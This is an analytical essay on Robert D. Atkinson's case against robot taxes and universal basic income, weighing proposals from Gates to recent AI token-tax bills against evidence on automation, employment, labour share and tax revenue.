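# Robert D. Atkinson's case against robot taxes and universal basic income

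## The proposals Atkinson was answering

A robot tax is any tax meant to make automating work more expensive, whether it is a levy on machines or the loss of a deduction for buying them. Supporters hope it would slow job losses, replace the revenue governments lose when wages disappear, or both. Robert D. Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, considers the idea harmful. In *The Case Against Taxing Robots*, published by ITIF in April 2019, he argued that governments should help firms buy more machines, because pay cannot rise for long unless each hour of work produces more. He also rejects universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to every adult regardless of income or employment, which others have proposed to remedy the same feared job losses.

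Atkinson started ITIF in 2006 and led it for about twenty years. Daniel Castro took over as president on May 4, 2026 (ITIF 2026), and Atkinson is now a senior fellow. He has a doctorate in city and regional planning and worked for the Congressional Office of Technology Assessment and the Progressive Policy Institute before starting ITIF. His ITIF staff biography, *Robert D. Atkinson*, lists appointments to advisory bodies under every president from Bill Clinton to Joe Biden.

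ITIF describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan research institute. It is a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by gifts from companies, foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, the AI developer Anthropic and the robot maker Boston Dynamics among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Some of these firms sell products that a robot tax would make more expensive. That is a good reason to check Atkinson's evidence, but it does not refute it. The donors' interests also differ, since Anthropic's chief executive has floated the idea of a tax on AI revenue.

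### Gates and the $50,000 worker

Proposals to tax robots are older than 2017, but Atkinson traces their popularity to an interview that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave in February of that year (Delaney 2017, *Bill Gates*). Delaney asked him about taxing the installation of factory robots to pay for retraining. Gates gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays income tax and payroll tax on the earnings. In the United States, payroll tax funds Social Security pensions and Medicare, the health insurance of the elderly. Employer and employee each owe 7.65 percent of wages, so a $50,000 wage yields $7,650 in payroll tax before any income tax. If a robot takes over the work, the government loses that revenue. Gates thought it should tax the robot "at a similar level", partly through the firm's profits from saving labour and partly through a direct tax on the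 machine.

Gates wanted the tax to provide time and money. He expected machines to become good enough at warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at roughly the same time, within about twenty years, and he was willing to slow their adoption "somewhat" while governments learned which transition programmes worked and which communities needed them. The money would fund work that people do well and that societies have too little of, such as caring for the elderly, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs. He said business would not organise this by itself because much of the benefit would go to people with low incomes.

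The aims conflict, because a tax high enough to keep firms from buying robots raises little revenue. Gates did not name a rate, so it is hard to know which aim he would have given up first.

Atkinson objected even to the aim of slowing adoption, which Gates had offered as a breathing space, because he thought it would further slow an economy that was already growing too slowly. He measured economic health by labour productivity, which means output per hour worked. If a workshop goes from making ten chairs an hour by hand to thirty with a machine, with the same staff, its labour productivity triples. US labour productivity had grown by only 1.2 percent a year since 2008, he wrote, half the rate of the previous thirteen years, and he saw this as the main reason wages had stagnated.

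Few legislators acted on the idea at the time. Members of the European Parliament considered taxing robot owners to pay for retraining but, as Delaney noted, voted the proposal down on February 16, 2017. South Korea's government came closer to a robot tax when it reduced tax incentives for firms that invest in automation. Atkinson thought this bordered on folly for a country with weak productivity growth and many workers nearing retirement.

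### Other ways to tax a robot

Like the Korean measure, the proposal by legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider works through tax deductions. Their 2018 article "Should Robots Pay Taxes?" is one of Atkinson's main targets. When a firm buys a $100,000 machine, tax law normally requires it to depreciate the machine, which means deducting the cost over several years, for instance $20,000 a year for five years. Expensing lets the firm deduct the whole $100,000 in the first year. The total deduction is the same, but the firm gets the tax saving sooner and can put the money to use. Abbott and Bogenschneider suggested that highly automated firms should automatically lose part of their depreciation beyond some threshold. This would increase what those firms owe under the existing tax without creating a new one. Atkinson instead wanted Congress to make expensing permanent and add a tax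 credit for investment.

Such a threshold requires a tax office to measure how automated a firm is, and there is no agreed way to do that. Even researchers who favour taxing AI doubt that it would work well. In *Position*, a conference paper from Oxford, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) rated lost deductions low on how easily auditors could check them.

Xavier Oberson, a professor at the University of Geneva, addressed a problem that Gates had not. A robot earns no wage, so there is nothing obvious to tax. Oberson proposed giving robots a tax personality. The law would treat a robot as a taxpayer with its own income, imputed from the work it does, and would charge income tax and social security contributions on that amount. Atkinson joked about this, asking whether the tax authorities would jail a robot that failed to pay and whether it could retire after forty years. The jokes are less effective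 than he supposes, because a company is also a legal person that pays tax and cannot go to jail. They also do not apply to a simpler version that Oberson offered, in which the robot's owner pays a lump sum.

William Meisel proposed a tax that depends on the ratio of a company's profit to what it pays its employees, rather than on its use of robots. A firm with $300 million in profit and $100 million in pay has a ratio of 3, while a restaurant chain with $10 million in profit and the same payroll has a ratio of 0.1 and would owe far less. The figures are easy to get, but the ratio doesn't measure automation, since a company that lives on a valuable patent scores high even if it owns no robots. Atkinson objected to a similar tax, based on sales per employee, on the grounds that it would suit a country that wanted to be like India, where most companies sell far less per worker than American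 ones do.

By the 2020 presidential campaign, candidates were running on these ideas. Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, published a plan in September 2019, five months after Atkinson's report. Under the plan, a large company that automated jobs away without offering its workers adequate replacements would have owed five years of payroll tax on each lost job, all at once. For Gates's $50,000 worker, that comes to about $19,000, counting only the employer's share. The revenue would have paid for new jobs in infrastructure, health care and green energy. De Blasio also wanted a federal agency that would have to approve automation before firms could use it to eliminate jobs.

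Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur in the same race, shared the fear but proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month, whether or not they worked. He would have raised much of the money through a value-added tax, a tax on consumption that firms collect at each stage of production. Unlike de Blasio's plan, Yang's would not have made it more expensive for employers to eliminate jobs.

### From robots to tokens

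None of these plans became law, and by 2025 the worry had shifted from factory robots to software. In October of that year, Senator Bernie Sanders released *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which Atkinson later answered. The staff wanted Congress to end fast write-offs for AI and automation, which they expected to raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. They also proposed a robot tax in the form of a direct excise, a tax on a particular product, but did not give a rate. They called for a 32-hour week with no loss in pay, and for large firms to give at least 20 percent of their stock to workers.

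The report is best known for its estimate that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. The staff took 15,638 task descriptions, covering 774 occupations, from a federal database and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether technology could perform each task within the decade. The possible answers were not at all, with a human in the loop, partly, or fully. The staff gave core tasks double weight, converted each occupation's ratings into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

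The weakest step in the estimate is from tasks a machine could do to jobs lost. A language model's rating that a machine could do most of an office clerk's work does not settle whether an employer would find the machine cheaper or would give the clerk other things to do. The estimate also leaves out any new jobs. The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and offered the figure as one possible future. The projected losses include 40 percent of home health aides' jobs and 65 percent of teaching assistants' jobs, the very work that Gates, in the 2017 interview, had hoped displaced workers would move into.

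Proposals for an excise tax on AI usually tax tokens, the fragments of text, each about the length of a short word, that language models read and write. Developers charge their business customers by the token, and a token tax adds a percentage to that bill. At 10 percent, the developer owes ten cents in tax on a dollar's worth of tokens. A compute tax falls on the calculations the model performs. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax because engineers keep finding ways to get the same answer from fewer calculations. If a developer halves the computing behind a thousand-token answer, the compute tax on it also halves, even though the answer replaces as much human work as before.

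To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with an AI service would then pay no tax on it, even though a robot tax is supposed to discourage that purchase. They also present enforcement as a chief advantage of the token tax, but concede that researchers cannot yet verify token counts from outside, so auditors would for now need access to the model's inner workings. Firms that run a freely available model on their own machines would be even harder to tax because they buy no tokens.

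Gates returned to the subject in August 2026 with an essay of almost 6,000 words. Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* that he now wants to tax both AI tokens and robots. Gates argues that an employer who hires a person pays payroll tax on the wages, while one who buys a robot can usually write it off at once, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." Economists dispute how strong this nudge is. He says the tax would slow the move away from human labour "a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, and he would design it to spare uses that make medicine and education cheaper.

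Gates is less sure than he was about where displaced workers should go. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the text, he wrote that one cannot tell a 55-year-old who has spent his career in construction to work in elder care and expect him to find it fulfilling. He would therefore keep some work for people only, a domain he calls "Human Reserved", according to The National (2026).

In the essay, Gates also replies to critics. In 2017 Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had called the robot tax "protectionism against progress", and Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, had warned that it would lower growth and, where robots and workers complement each other, reduce hiring and wage growth as well. Gates grants that the tax is not optimally efficient, but he argues that the critics leave out the value of work to people and society beyond its output, and that a world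 with so much innovation can accept "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed." He therefore agrees with Atkinson that the tax would reduce efficiency, but considers this less important. His argument depends on the inefficiency being small, and he offers no estimate of it.

By then, three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, had proposed a token tax in U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044, dated August 6, 2026. Large AI companies would owe the greater of 2 percent of the value of their tokens and 3 percent of their AI revenue, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. The token charge would be the larger one only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as might happen if a company gave much of its service away. The sponsors' announcement, Office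 of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), adds that a company deploying an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. The revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

Casar pointed out in The American Prospect that AI companies already meter usage to bill for it. He also argued, in a passage that Common Dreams quoted, that a token tax, unlike an ordinary corporate tax, brings in money when employers lay people off before the AI companies make any profit. The tax is less closely tied to job losses than he suggests, because the starting rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and go up as it rises, whatever the cause. A recession unrelated to AI would therefore raise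 the tax on AI. When unemployment is low, companies would pay the tax on tokens that help workers as well as on tokens that replace them.

Other proposals would tax the same companies in different ways. Osmonbekov reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren has suggested a tax based partly on the energy that data centres consume. Senator Bernie Sanders has since gone furthest. Under the text his office released, AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares that leaves the government with half of their equity. That would change who owns the gains from AI, but it would not tax the automation of a given job, so it is not a robot tax in the sense that Atkinson attacks.

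### The three claims

Atkinson sorts the case for robot taxes into three claims. The first is that governments will need to tax robots to replace revenue lost to automation. Governments rely largely on taxes on work. Atkinson quotes Eduardo Porter of the *New York Times*, who counted income taxes as half of what the Internal Revenue Service collects and payroll taxes as another third. If machines do the work, that revenue shrinks, and Oberson added that spending on the unemployed would grow at the same time.

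The second claim is that inequality will grow without a robot tax. The argument concerns the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes mainly to the owners of companies, land and buildings. Supporters argue that as machines replace workers, more of the national income will go to the machines' owners. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky warned of "a new serfdom" unless societies act together to control the pace and type of innovation.

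The third claim is that the tax code already distorts firms' decisions to automate. It taxes labour and gives deductions for equipment, so firms sometimes automate to save tax even when a person would do the job at a lower real cost. Porter, Abbott and Bogenschneider, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have all made versions of this argument. They say that taxing robots, or merely ending the deductions that favour them, would make the economy more efficient because firms would then buy only machines that are worth their real cost.

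## Whether automation shrinks tax revenue and workers' share of income

Atkinson answers the first two claims with the same argument. Tax revenue and the labour share would both fall if automation left fewer people in work or held down their pay, but he thinks it does neither. In his 2019 report for ITIF, he wrote that people who expect mass unemployment count the workers a machine replaces but leave out second-order effects, meaning the spending and hiring that follow when the savings from automation reach consumers, workers or owners.

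### From a cheaper product to a new job

Suppose a furniture maker replaces workers whose pay totals $1 million a year with machines that cost $600,000 a year, saving $400,000. If its competitors buy the same machines, they all have to cut prices to keep their customers, who soon get most of the $400,000. The customers spend it on restaurant meals and home repairs, so restaurants and builders hire. The other $600,000 goes to the machine makers, who have staff and suppliers of their own. Somebody still spends the full $1 million, so the effect on tax revenue and workers' share of income depends on who earns it.

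Some predictions of mass unemployment rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes is gone for good. In his 2017 essay *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and the Future of Work*, Atkinson asked what an average American household would do if its income rose from $60,000 to $240,000. He answered that it would travel more, eat out more, buy better health care and pay more tax, so there would be plenty left for people to do.

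The argument is weaker if the furniture maker has no serious competitors, because it can then keep its prices the same and take the $400,000 as profit. The owners will spend or invest some of it, which may still create jobs, but income has moved from wages to profit, as the second claim predicts. Atkinson accepts this logic but replies that nobody has made a convincing case that new technology will lead to monopoly in virtually all sectors. His opponents don't need to show that, because monopoly in a few large industries would be enough to lower the labour share.

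Atkinson's argument faces a more serious problem if machines can also do the new jobs. The restaurant, for example, might get more orders but buy a cooking robot to fill them. This worry does not involve the lump-of-labour fallacy, since one can believe that human wants are endless and still doubt that people will remain the cheapest way to satisfy them. Atkinson also relies on the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates when unemployment rises, until spending restores full employment. Lower rates do make firms spend more, but they also make it cheaper to borrow for a robot. His argument therefore depends on the premise that machines will be unable to do most work.

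### Studies of robots and employment

Germany has many more robots per worker than the United States, so it is a good place to look for job losses. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) compared 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. They had no count of robots by county, so they predicted one from local industry. For example, they assigned a county with many car workers in 1994 a large share of the robots that carmakers later installed nationwide. Counties with more predicted robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in services, especially services sold to businesses. An earlier version, *German Robots* (2017), estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs. That amounts to roughly 275,000 jobs over the two decades, or almost 23 percent of the total decline in manufacturing employment.

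Atkinson cites this research as evidence that robots do not reduce total employment. It supports him on that point, but less so on pay. In *Adjusting to Robots*, a talk on the same project, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) reported that wages and the labour share fell while productivity rose. For the final article, they followed individual workers and found that average earnings had hardly changed. Workers who stayed at their plant moved into better-paid tasks, but those who had to leave lost earnings and did not easily recover. Young people starting out found fewer factory jobs.

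Acemoglu and Restrepo's "Robots and Jobs" had already used this method on local labour markets in the United States and found that robots reduced both employment and wages, with little growth elsewhere to offset the losses. When Dauth and colleagues repeated the analysis for Germany, they found direct losses about half as large, concentrated in places with weaker unions. Labour institutions may therefore explain part of the difference between the countries.

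Atkinson reasonably objects that regional comparisons miss gains that reach every region equally. A town that makes cars may lose jobs to robots while people all over the country buy cheaper cars and spend the savings on other things. But the German study also compares regions, so he cannot use this objection to dismiss the American result and keep the German one. His own national evidence is weak. Across fifteen EU countries from 1997 to 2015, he found a correlation of 0.15 between productivity growth and growth in hours worked, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with so few countries.

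The best evidence for Atkinson's chain of effects comes from research that estimated its steps separately. In *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (2016), Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn studied technology that took over routine tasks in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. The technology directly destroyed many jobs, but cheaper products raised demand, including local spending, and this created more jobs than were lost. Atkinson quotes this result from the abstract of a later version (2018) but leaves out the next sentence, which makes the finding conditional on how the gains from technology are distributed. As in the furniture maker example, if the gains go to people who spend little of them locally, fewer local jobs follow.

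In ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), Atkinson and John Wu used census data to compare the mix of American occupations from decade to decade since 1850. For each occupation, they judged whether technology was the likely cause of a change (ITIF 2017). They measured disruption by occupational churn, which adds the jobs gained in growing occupations to the jobs lost in shrinking ones. If clerks lose 100 jobs and nurses gain 150, churn is 250. They found that churn had fallen to a historic low.

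Atkinson adds that employment grew at the same rate as the labour force over those 165 years, despite the tractor and the automatic telephone switch. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the labour force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, so somebody who stops looking for work after a layoff disappears from both figures. The record does rule out a steady rise in unemployment from mechanisation, but it doesn't show what happens when machines can take the replacement jobs too, since tractors could not do the work of telephone operators.

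### The IMF model

The economists Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna, writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), modelled that possibility in "Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer is Yes)", using four versions of an economy with robots. According to Atkinson, in all four versions robots raise output but reduce wages, at least at first, and inequality grows.

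Atkinson calls the assumptions of all four versions unrealistic. His example is the first, in which robots can do every job. He says even the keenest believers in the technology would not expect that. This objection is reasonable, but he gives no comparable reason for rejecting the other three.

Atkinson also complains that the economists ignored second-order effects. This seems to conflict with his description of their models as general equilibrium models, which track how all income in an economy is earned and spent. In such a model, the savings from automation are spent, but wages can still fall because workers compete with robots for the jobs that the spending creates.

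His last objection is that wages are sticky. Minimum-wage laws, union contracts and employers' wish to keep their staff's goodwill prevent pay from falling even when unemployment rises. He may well be right, but this does not fix the problem with his argument. If employers want fewer workers and cannot cut pay, they cut jobs or stop hiring, and his argument again depends on the Federal Reserve.

### Where the labour share went

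Atkinson disputes the claim, often made by supporters of robot taxes, that labour's share of income has already fallen. About 16 percent of American gross income covers depreciation, the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment, and about 7 percent goes to business taxes. Neither is available for workers or owners to take home. Excluding both, he calculates that labour received 69 percent of net income in 1949 and about 70 percent in 2017.

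By his own figures, labour's share of net income rose between those two years to about 73 percent in the early 1990s, then fell by some three points during the decades when computers and industrial robots spread. He attributes the fall to housing. Between 1997 and 2017, labour's share of gross income fell by 1.8 points, while the share going to rental income rose by 2.1 points and the share going to corporate profits and net interest together rose by only 0.5. He concluded that the decline had "nothing to do with capital becoming more important than labor."

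The housing figures are evidence against blaming robots for the whole decline in workers' share of income, but "nothing" is too strong. Shares of income always add up to 100 percent, so a rise in rent's share must coincide with a fall in another share, whatever caused either one. Combining profits with interest can also hide a rise in profits when interest rates are falling, as they were in those years. A shift of income toward housing could still reduce tax revenue, because much of the rental income in the national accounts is rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which the United States does not tax.

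Economists have proposed several other causes for the fall in workers' share of income. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman blame cheaper equipment, which led firms to replace workers with machines. This explanation is the closest to the one robot-tax supporters give. David Autor and colleagues point to "superstar" firms, which spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages than the rivals they have taken business from. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin stress the offshoring of labour-intensive production, and other researchers stress the decline of unions; a robot tax would do little about either.

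ITIF's later figures are less reassuring than Atkinson's. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) reports that the gross labour share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, and calls it relatively stable. In 2023 the share was 57 percent, the bottom of that range.

Atkinson also addresses inequality among workers. He expects machines to take mainly low-wage jobs. He reports a correlation between an occupation's average wage and its risk of automation of −0.59 in one set of estimates and −0.52 in ITIF's own. He reasons that as low-wage jobs disappear and the savings from automation create demand across the economy, a larger share of the remaining jobs will pay middle or high wages.

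That is true of the jobs, but not necessarily of the people who held them. In a group of ten workers, five earning $15 an hour and five earning $40, the average wage is $27.50. If machines replace three of the $15 workers and those three find $40 jobs, inequality falls. If they find no work, the average wage of those still employed rises to about $33, although nobody has had a raise. Atkinson says that many low-wage workers have more skills than their jobs require and that training could help the others. The German evidence is less encouraging, since robots there widened the gap between workers who kept their place at a plant and similar workers who lost theirs. Atkinson's claim that there is "no evidence or logic" behind the fear of rising inequality goes too far.

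### How far the labour share must fall before revenue does

ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published in June 2026, says that labour's share of income would have to drop by 5 percentage points in a single year for tax revenue to decline, while historically it has fallen by an average of about 0.1 percent a year.

The calculation appeared in ITIF's post on the tax base a month earlier. Revenue starts at $4.7 trillion and would reach about $4.9 trillion a year later if the economy grew and the labour share stayed at 57 percent. ITIF then lowered the share one point at a time, subtracting 17 cents of tax for each dollar of lost wages, until revenue fell below $4.7 trillion. This happened at the fifth point, so the threshold is a fall in the labour share of between four and five points. ITIF did not count any extra tax on the profits or rents that replace the wages, which biases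 the threshold downward. The 17 percent labour tax rate biases it upward if the true rate is higher.

A hypothetical economy of $100 illustrates how much those choices matter. Workers receive $57, taxed at 25 percent, and the other $43 is taxed at 12.5 percent, so the government collects $19.63. Growth of 4 percent would add 79 cents. But each percentage point of income that shifts from wages to other income costs the government 13 cents, so a shift of six points cancels the gain. If other income is taxed at only 5 percent, growth adds 66 cents and each point costs 21 cents, so a shift of about three points cancels the gain.

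| Tax rate on other income | Revenue at the start | Fall in labour share that cancels 4% growth | Fall that cancels 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 19.6% of GDP | 6.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 5% | 16.4% of GDP | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |

Both rates have some basis. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report for the research institute RAND, estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour, which fits the higher figure. The lower one matches an Internal Revenue Service study, cited in Fortune (2026), that found an effective tax rate of around 5 percent on capital gains. That rate is probably too low for capital income as a whole, because companies also pay tax on their profits.

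The column for 2 percent growth matters because ITIF's growth rate includes inflation, and revenue that stays level in dollars buys less each year as prices rise. After adjusting for inflation, the American economy has grown by about 2 percent a year in recent decades. At that rate, the thresholds are about half as high.

Even so, a three-point fall in labour's share in one year would be extraordinary, and ITIF is right that revenue in dollars is unlikely to shrink. A slow decline is more plausible and would reduce revenue relative to GDP from the first year. If labour's share fell by ten points over a decade, revenue would keep rising in dollars but drop from 16.4 to 14.4 percent of GDP in the 5 percent case, and from 19.6 to about 18.4 percent in the other. The government would then have a smaller share of GDP with which to pay teachers, nurses and soldiers, whose wages it has to keep competitive.

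Whether growth would make up for that is uncertain. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) considered a scenario in which AI speeds up productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years federal debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP, but higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of those points. Most of the improvement comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages. They add that part of the gain could vanish if lawmakers let spending catch up with the economy, as they generally have in the past.

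John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab are more optimistic about the near term. According to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), they project that rapid AI growth could raise annual federal revenue by as much as $216 billion by 2030, but by less if the gains go to capital. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) explains that the increase would be smaller because the top federal rate is 37 percent on wages but 21 percent on corporate income, and people hold much of their capital in retirement accounts and other sheltered forms.

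RAND's researchers are more worried because their analysis starts from job losses. In a November brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) puts taxes on labour at about two-thirds of federal revenue and estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next fifteen years. Lawyers, software developers and other highly paid workers would be hit hardest, the reverse of what Atkinson expected in 2019. Displacing high earners would hurt the budget more, because they pay a disproportionate share of income tax.

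RAND's four scenarios vary two conditions that Atkinson's argument also depends on: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. Price and Suresh find that with monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits, which the government taxes at about half the rate of wages. Selling at cost is no better for revenue. Competition passes the savings on to customers, as Atkinson says, but it also eliminates the profits, and falling prices can shrink the dollar incomes that governments tax. Revenue therefore falls unless customers' new spending creates new wages. Even if displaced workers find jobs at similar pay, Price and Suresh expect a fiscal shock as large as a recession's.

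Replacing lost revenue does not require a robot tax. Price and Suresh recommend relying more on corporate and excise taxes and closing routes for tax avoidance. An excise on AI would follow that advice, but so would a higher tax on profits, which would not single out automation.

### AI and jobs so far

Atkinson's premise about what machines cannot do rests largely on ITIF's own estimates. In the 2017 essay, he estimated that at most about 10 percent of jobs were at risk, after ITIF had manually reviewed 702 occupations. He also wrote that technological change "has always been gradual and always will be." ITIF now estimates that no more than about 8 percent of jobs are at high risk.

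Wenger's estimate, 10 to 15 percent of working hours, is not far above that, but it concerns different work. In 2017 Atkinson expected AI to help doctors make better diagnoses and to save executives some time, without replacing either. RAND's researchers expect the heaviest losses among well-paid professionals like these. Atkinson's argument does not cover the case where a displaced lawyer looks for other office work and finds that the same software can do it too.

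ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* attributes about 119,900 new jobs in 2024 to AI and links AI to only 12,700 layoffs, or 0.1 percent of all layoffs that year. These figures don't cover later years.

ITIF also cites research by Kharazian and colleagues, which found that firms making intensive use of AI increased their headcount by 10.2 percent within two years, and their entry-level staff by 12 percent. ITIF infers that AI complements workers. But these firms may have grown partly by taking business from competitors, which then hired less. Atkinson criticizes regional studies for looking only at the places that adopt robots, and the same criticism applies to a study of the firms that adopt AI.

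Layoffs may also be the wrong measure of automation's effect on employment. In Germany, few existing workers lost their jobs to robots. Factories adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, so counting layoffs there would have missed most of the effect.

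## Whether a tax on machines would slow growth

Atkinson objects to a robot tax mainly because he thinks it would slow growth. He argues that the tax would make equipment more expensive, so firms would buy less of it, and labour productivity, wages and tax revenue would then grow more slowly. There is good evidence that firms buy less equipment when it costs more, but the evidence for the later effects is weaker.

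### From the price of a machine to wages

Governments have subsidised machines far more often than they have taxed them, so the evidence on the first step comes from tax cuts. From 2001 to 2004, and again from 2008, Congress allowed bonus depreciation, which lets a firm deduct an extra share of a machine's cost in the year it buys it. A 100 percent bonus lets the firm deduct the full cost that year, which is called expensing. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, studied more than 120,000 firms, comparing industries that gained a lot from the bonus with those that gained little. Investment in eligible equipment rose relative to ineligible investment by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004, and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010. Atkinson quotes both figures correctly.

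Firms responded strongly to a small incentive. In Zwick and Mahon's example, a 50 percent bonus on $1 million of computers is worth about $20,000 to the buyer, or 2 percent of the price. If firms react as strongly to a price increase, even a modest robot tax would noticeably reduce purchases.

But the study measures a difference between industries, so it cannot give the effect on total investment. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as big ones, so a tax on large companies alone, like de Blasio's, would probably discourage less investment than these figures suggest. And because the bonuses were temporary, firms had a reason to bring forward purchases they would have made later.

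Atkinson relies mainly on Graetz and Michaels's *Robots at Work* (2018) to show that machines raise productivity. They studied industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, a figure Atkinson took from an earlier draft. He also cites a "subsequent study" by the pair, in which robots account for a tenth of the growth in GDP per person in rich countries. He presents this one finding as two, because his notes attribute the report to Graetz and Michaels in one place and to the Centre for Economics and Business Research, a London consultancy, in another.

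The 0.36 figure is less reliable than it looks. Graetz and Michaels ranked industries by how much their use of robots had grown, and used the rank instead of the number of robots. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) point out in *Robots at Work?* that most industries had hardly any robots. Moving from the 5th percentile to the middle of the ranking meant 0.087 more robots per million hours worked, while moving from the middle to the 95th percentile meant 7.8 more, but the two gaps count as equal in the ranking.

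When Bekhtiar and colleagues looked only at manufacturing, where nearly all the robots are, the productivity effect disappeared. It returned when they accounted for differences in the age and sex of the workforce, but the effect on wages then turned negative. They found no effect for 2008 to 2015. In another version of *Robots at Work?*, which covers manufacturing and mining, the productivity effect falls by half instead of disappearing. Graetz and Michaels themselves cautioned in Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* that each additional robot seems to contribute less than the one before.

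Even if the original estimate is right, a modest tax would not slow growth much. If it reduced robot purchases by a tenth and the gains fell in proportion, productivity growth would slow by less than 0.04 percentage points a year, and output per hour would be about 0.5 percent lower after fourteen years. A tax that also covered software and other machinery would slow growth more.

The effect of slower growth on workers depends on how closely their pay follows productivity. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, report that the median real wage in the United States grew by 16 percent between 1980 and 2017, while GDP per person doubled. Atkinson maintains that pay and productivity, properly measured, have grown together. But average pay can keep up while the median falls behind if most of the increase goes to people at the top, and Atkinson himself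 blamed rising inequality on a small group of very high earners. Faster productivity growth therefore does not guarantee the typical worker a raise, although slower growth would hold back average pay.

In the 2019 report for ITIF, Atkinson wrote that productivity growth of 3.6 percent would raise annual tax revenue by "$1,778 trillion per year in 2038", which is many times world output. He must have meant $1,778 billion. He equates the sum with 18 times federal spending on education, training, employment and social services, and the corrected figure would put that spending at a plausible $99 billion. But even $1,778 billion depends on productivity growing three times as fast as the 1.2 percent he reported for the years since 2008, and he gives no evidence that tax incentives could achieve that.

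### Taxing a worker and a machine

Supporters of robot taxes reply that the tax code already favours machines. Irwin and colleagues define a robot tax as one that restores neutrality by taxing automated work at about the same rate as human work.

Suppose a firm that pays 21 percent tax on its profit can get a job done by paying $100,000 in wages this year or by buying a $100,000 machine. It deducts the wages at once and saves $21,000 in tax, so the work costs $79,000. The machine also costs $79,000 if the firm can deduct its full price at once, which is called expensing. Under the ordinary American schedule for a five-year asset, the firm instead deducts $20,000 in the first year, $32,000 in the second and the rest over the next four. If it discounts future money at 7 percent a year, those tax savings are worth only about $18,700 to it. The machine then costs $81,300, so the profit tax slightly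 favours hiring the worker.

Payroll tax reverses this. The employer's share adds $7,650 to the wage bill, and even after the firm deducts that share too, the worker costs about $85,000.

| What the firm pays for | Cost before profit tax | Cost after profit tax |
|---|---|---|
| Wages alone | $100,000 | $79,000 |
| Machine, with expensing | $100,000 | $79,000 |
| Machine, with five-year depreciation | $100,000 | $81,300 |
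| Wages plus employer's payroll tax | $107,650 | $85,000 |

Acemoglu and colleagues made a much fuller comparison of this kind, which also includes the taxes workers and investors pay on their own income. They put the effective tax on labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The tax on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

The rate on machines is so low because expensing cancels the profit tax on an ordinary return. If the $100,000 machine earns $107,000 a year later, the firm has put in $79,000 of its own money and keeps $84,530 after tax. That is a 7 percent return, the same as it would earn with no tax. If the firm borrowed to buy the machine, it also deducts the interest, and the tax can become a subsidy.

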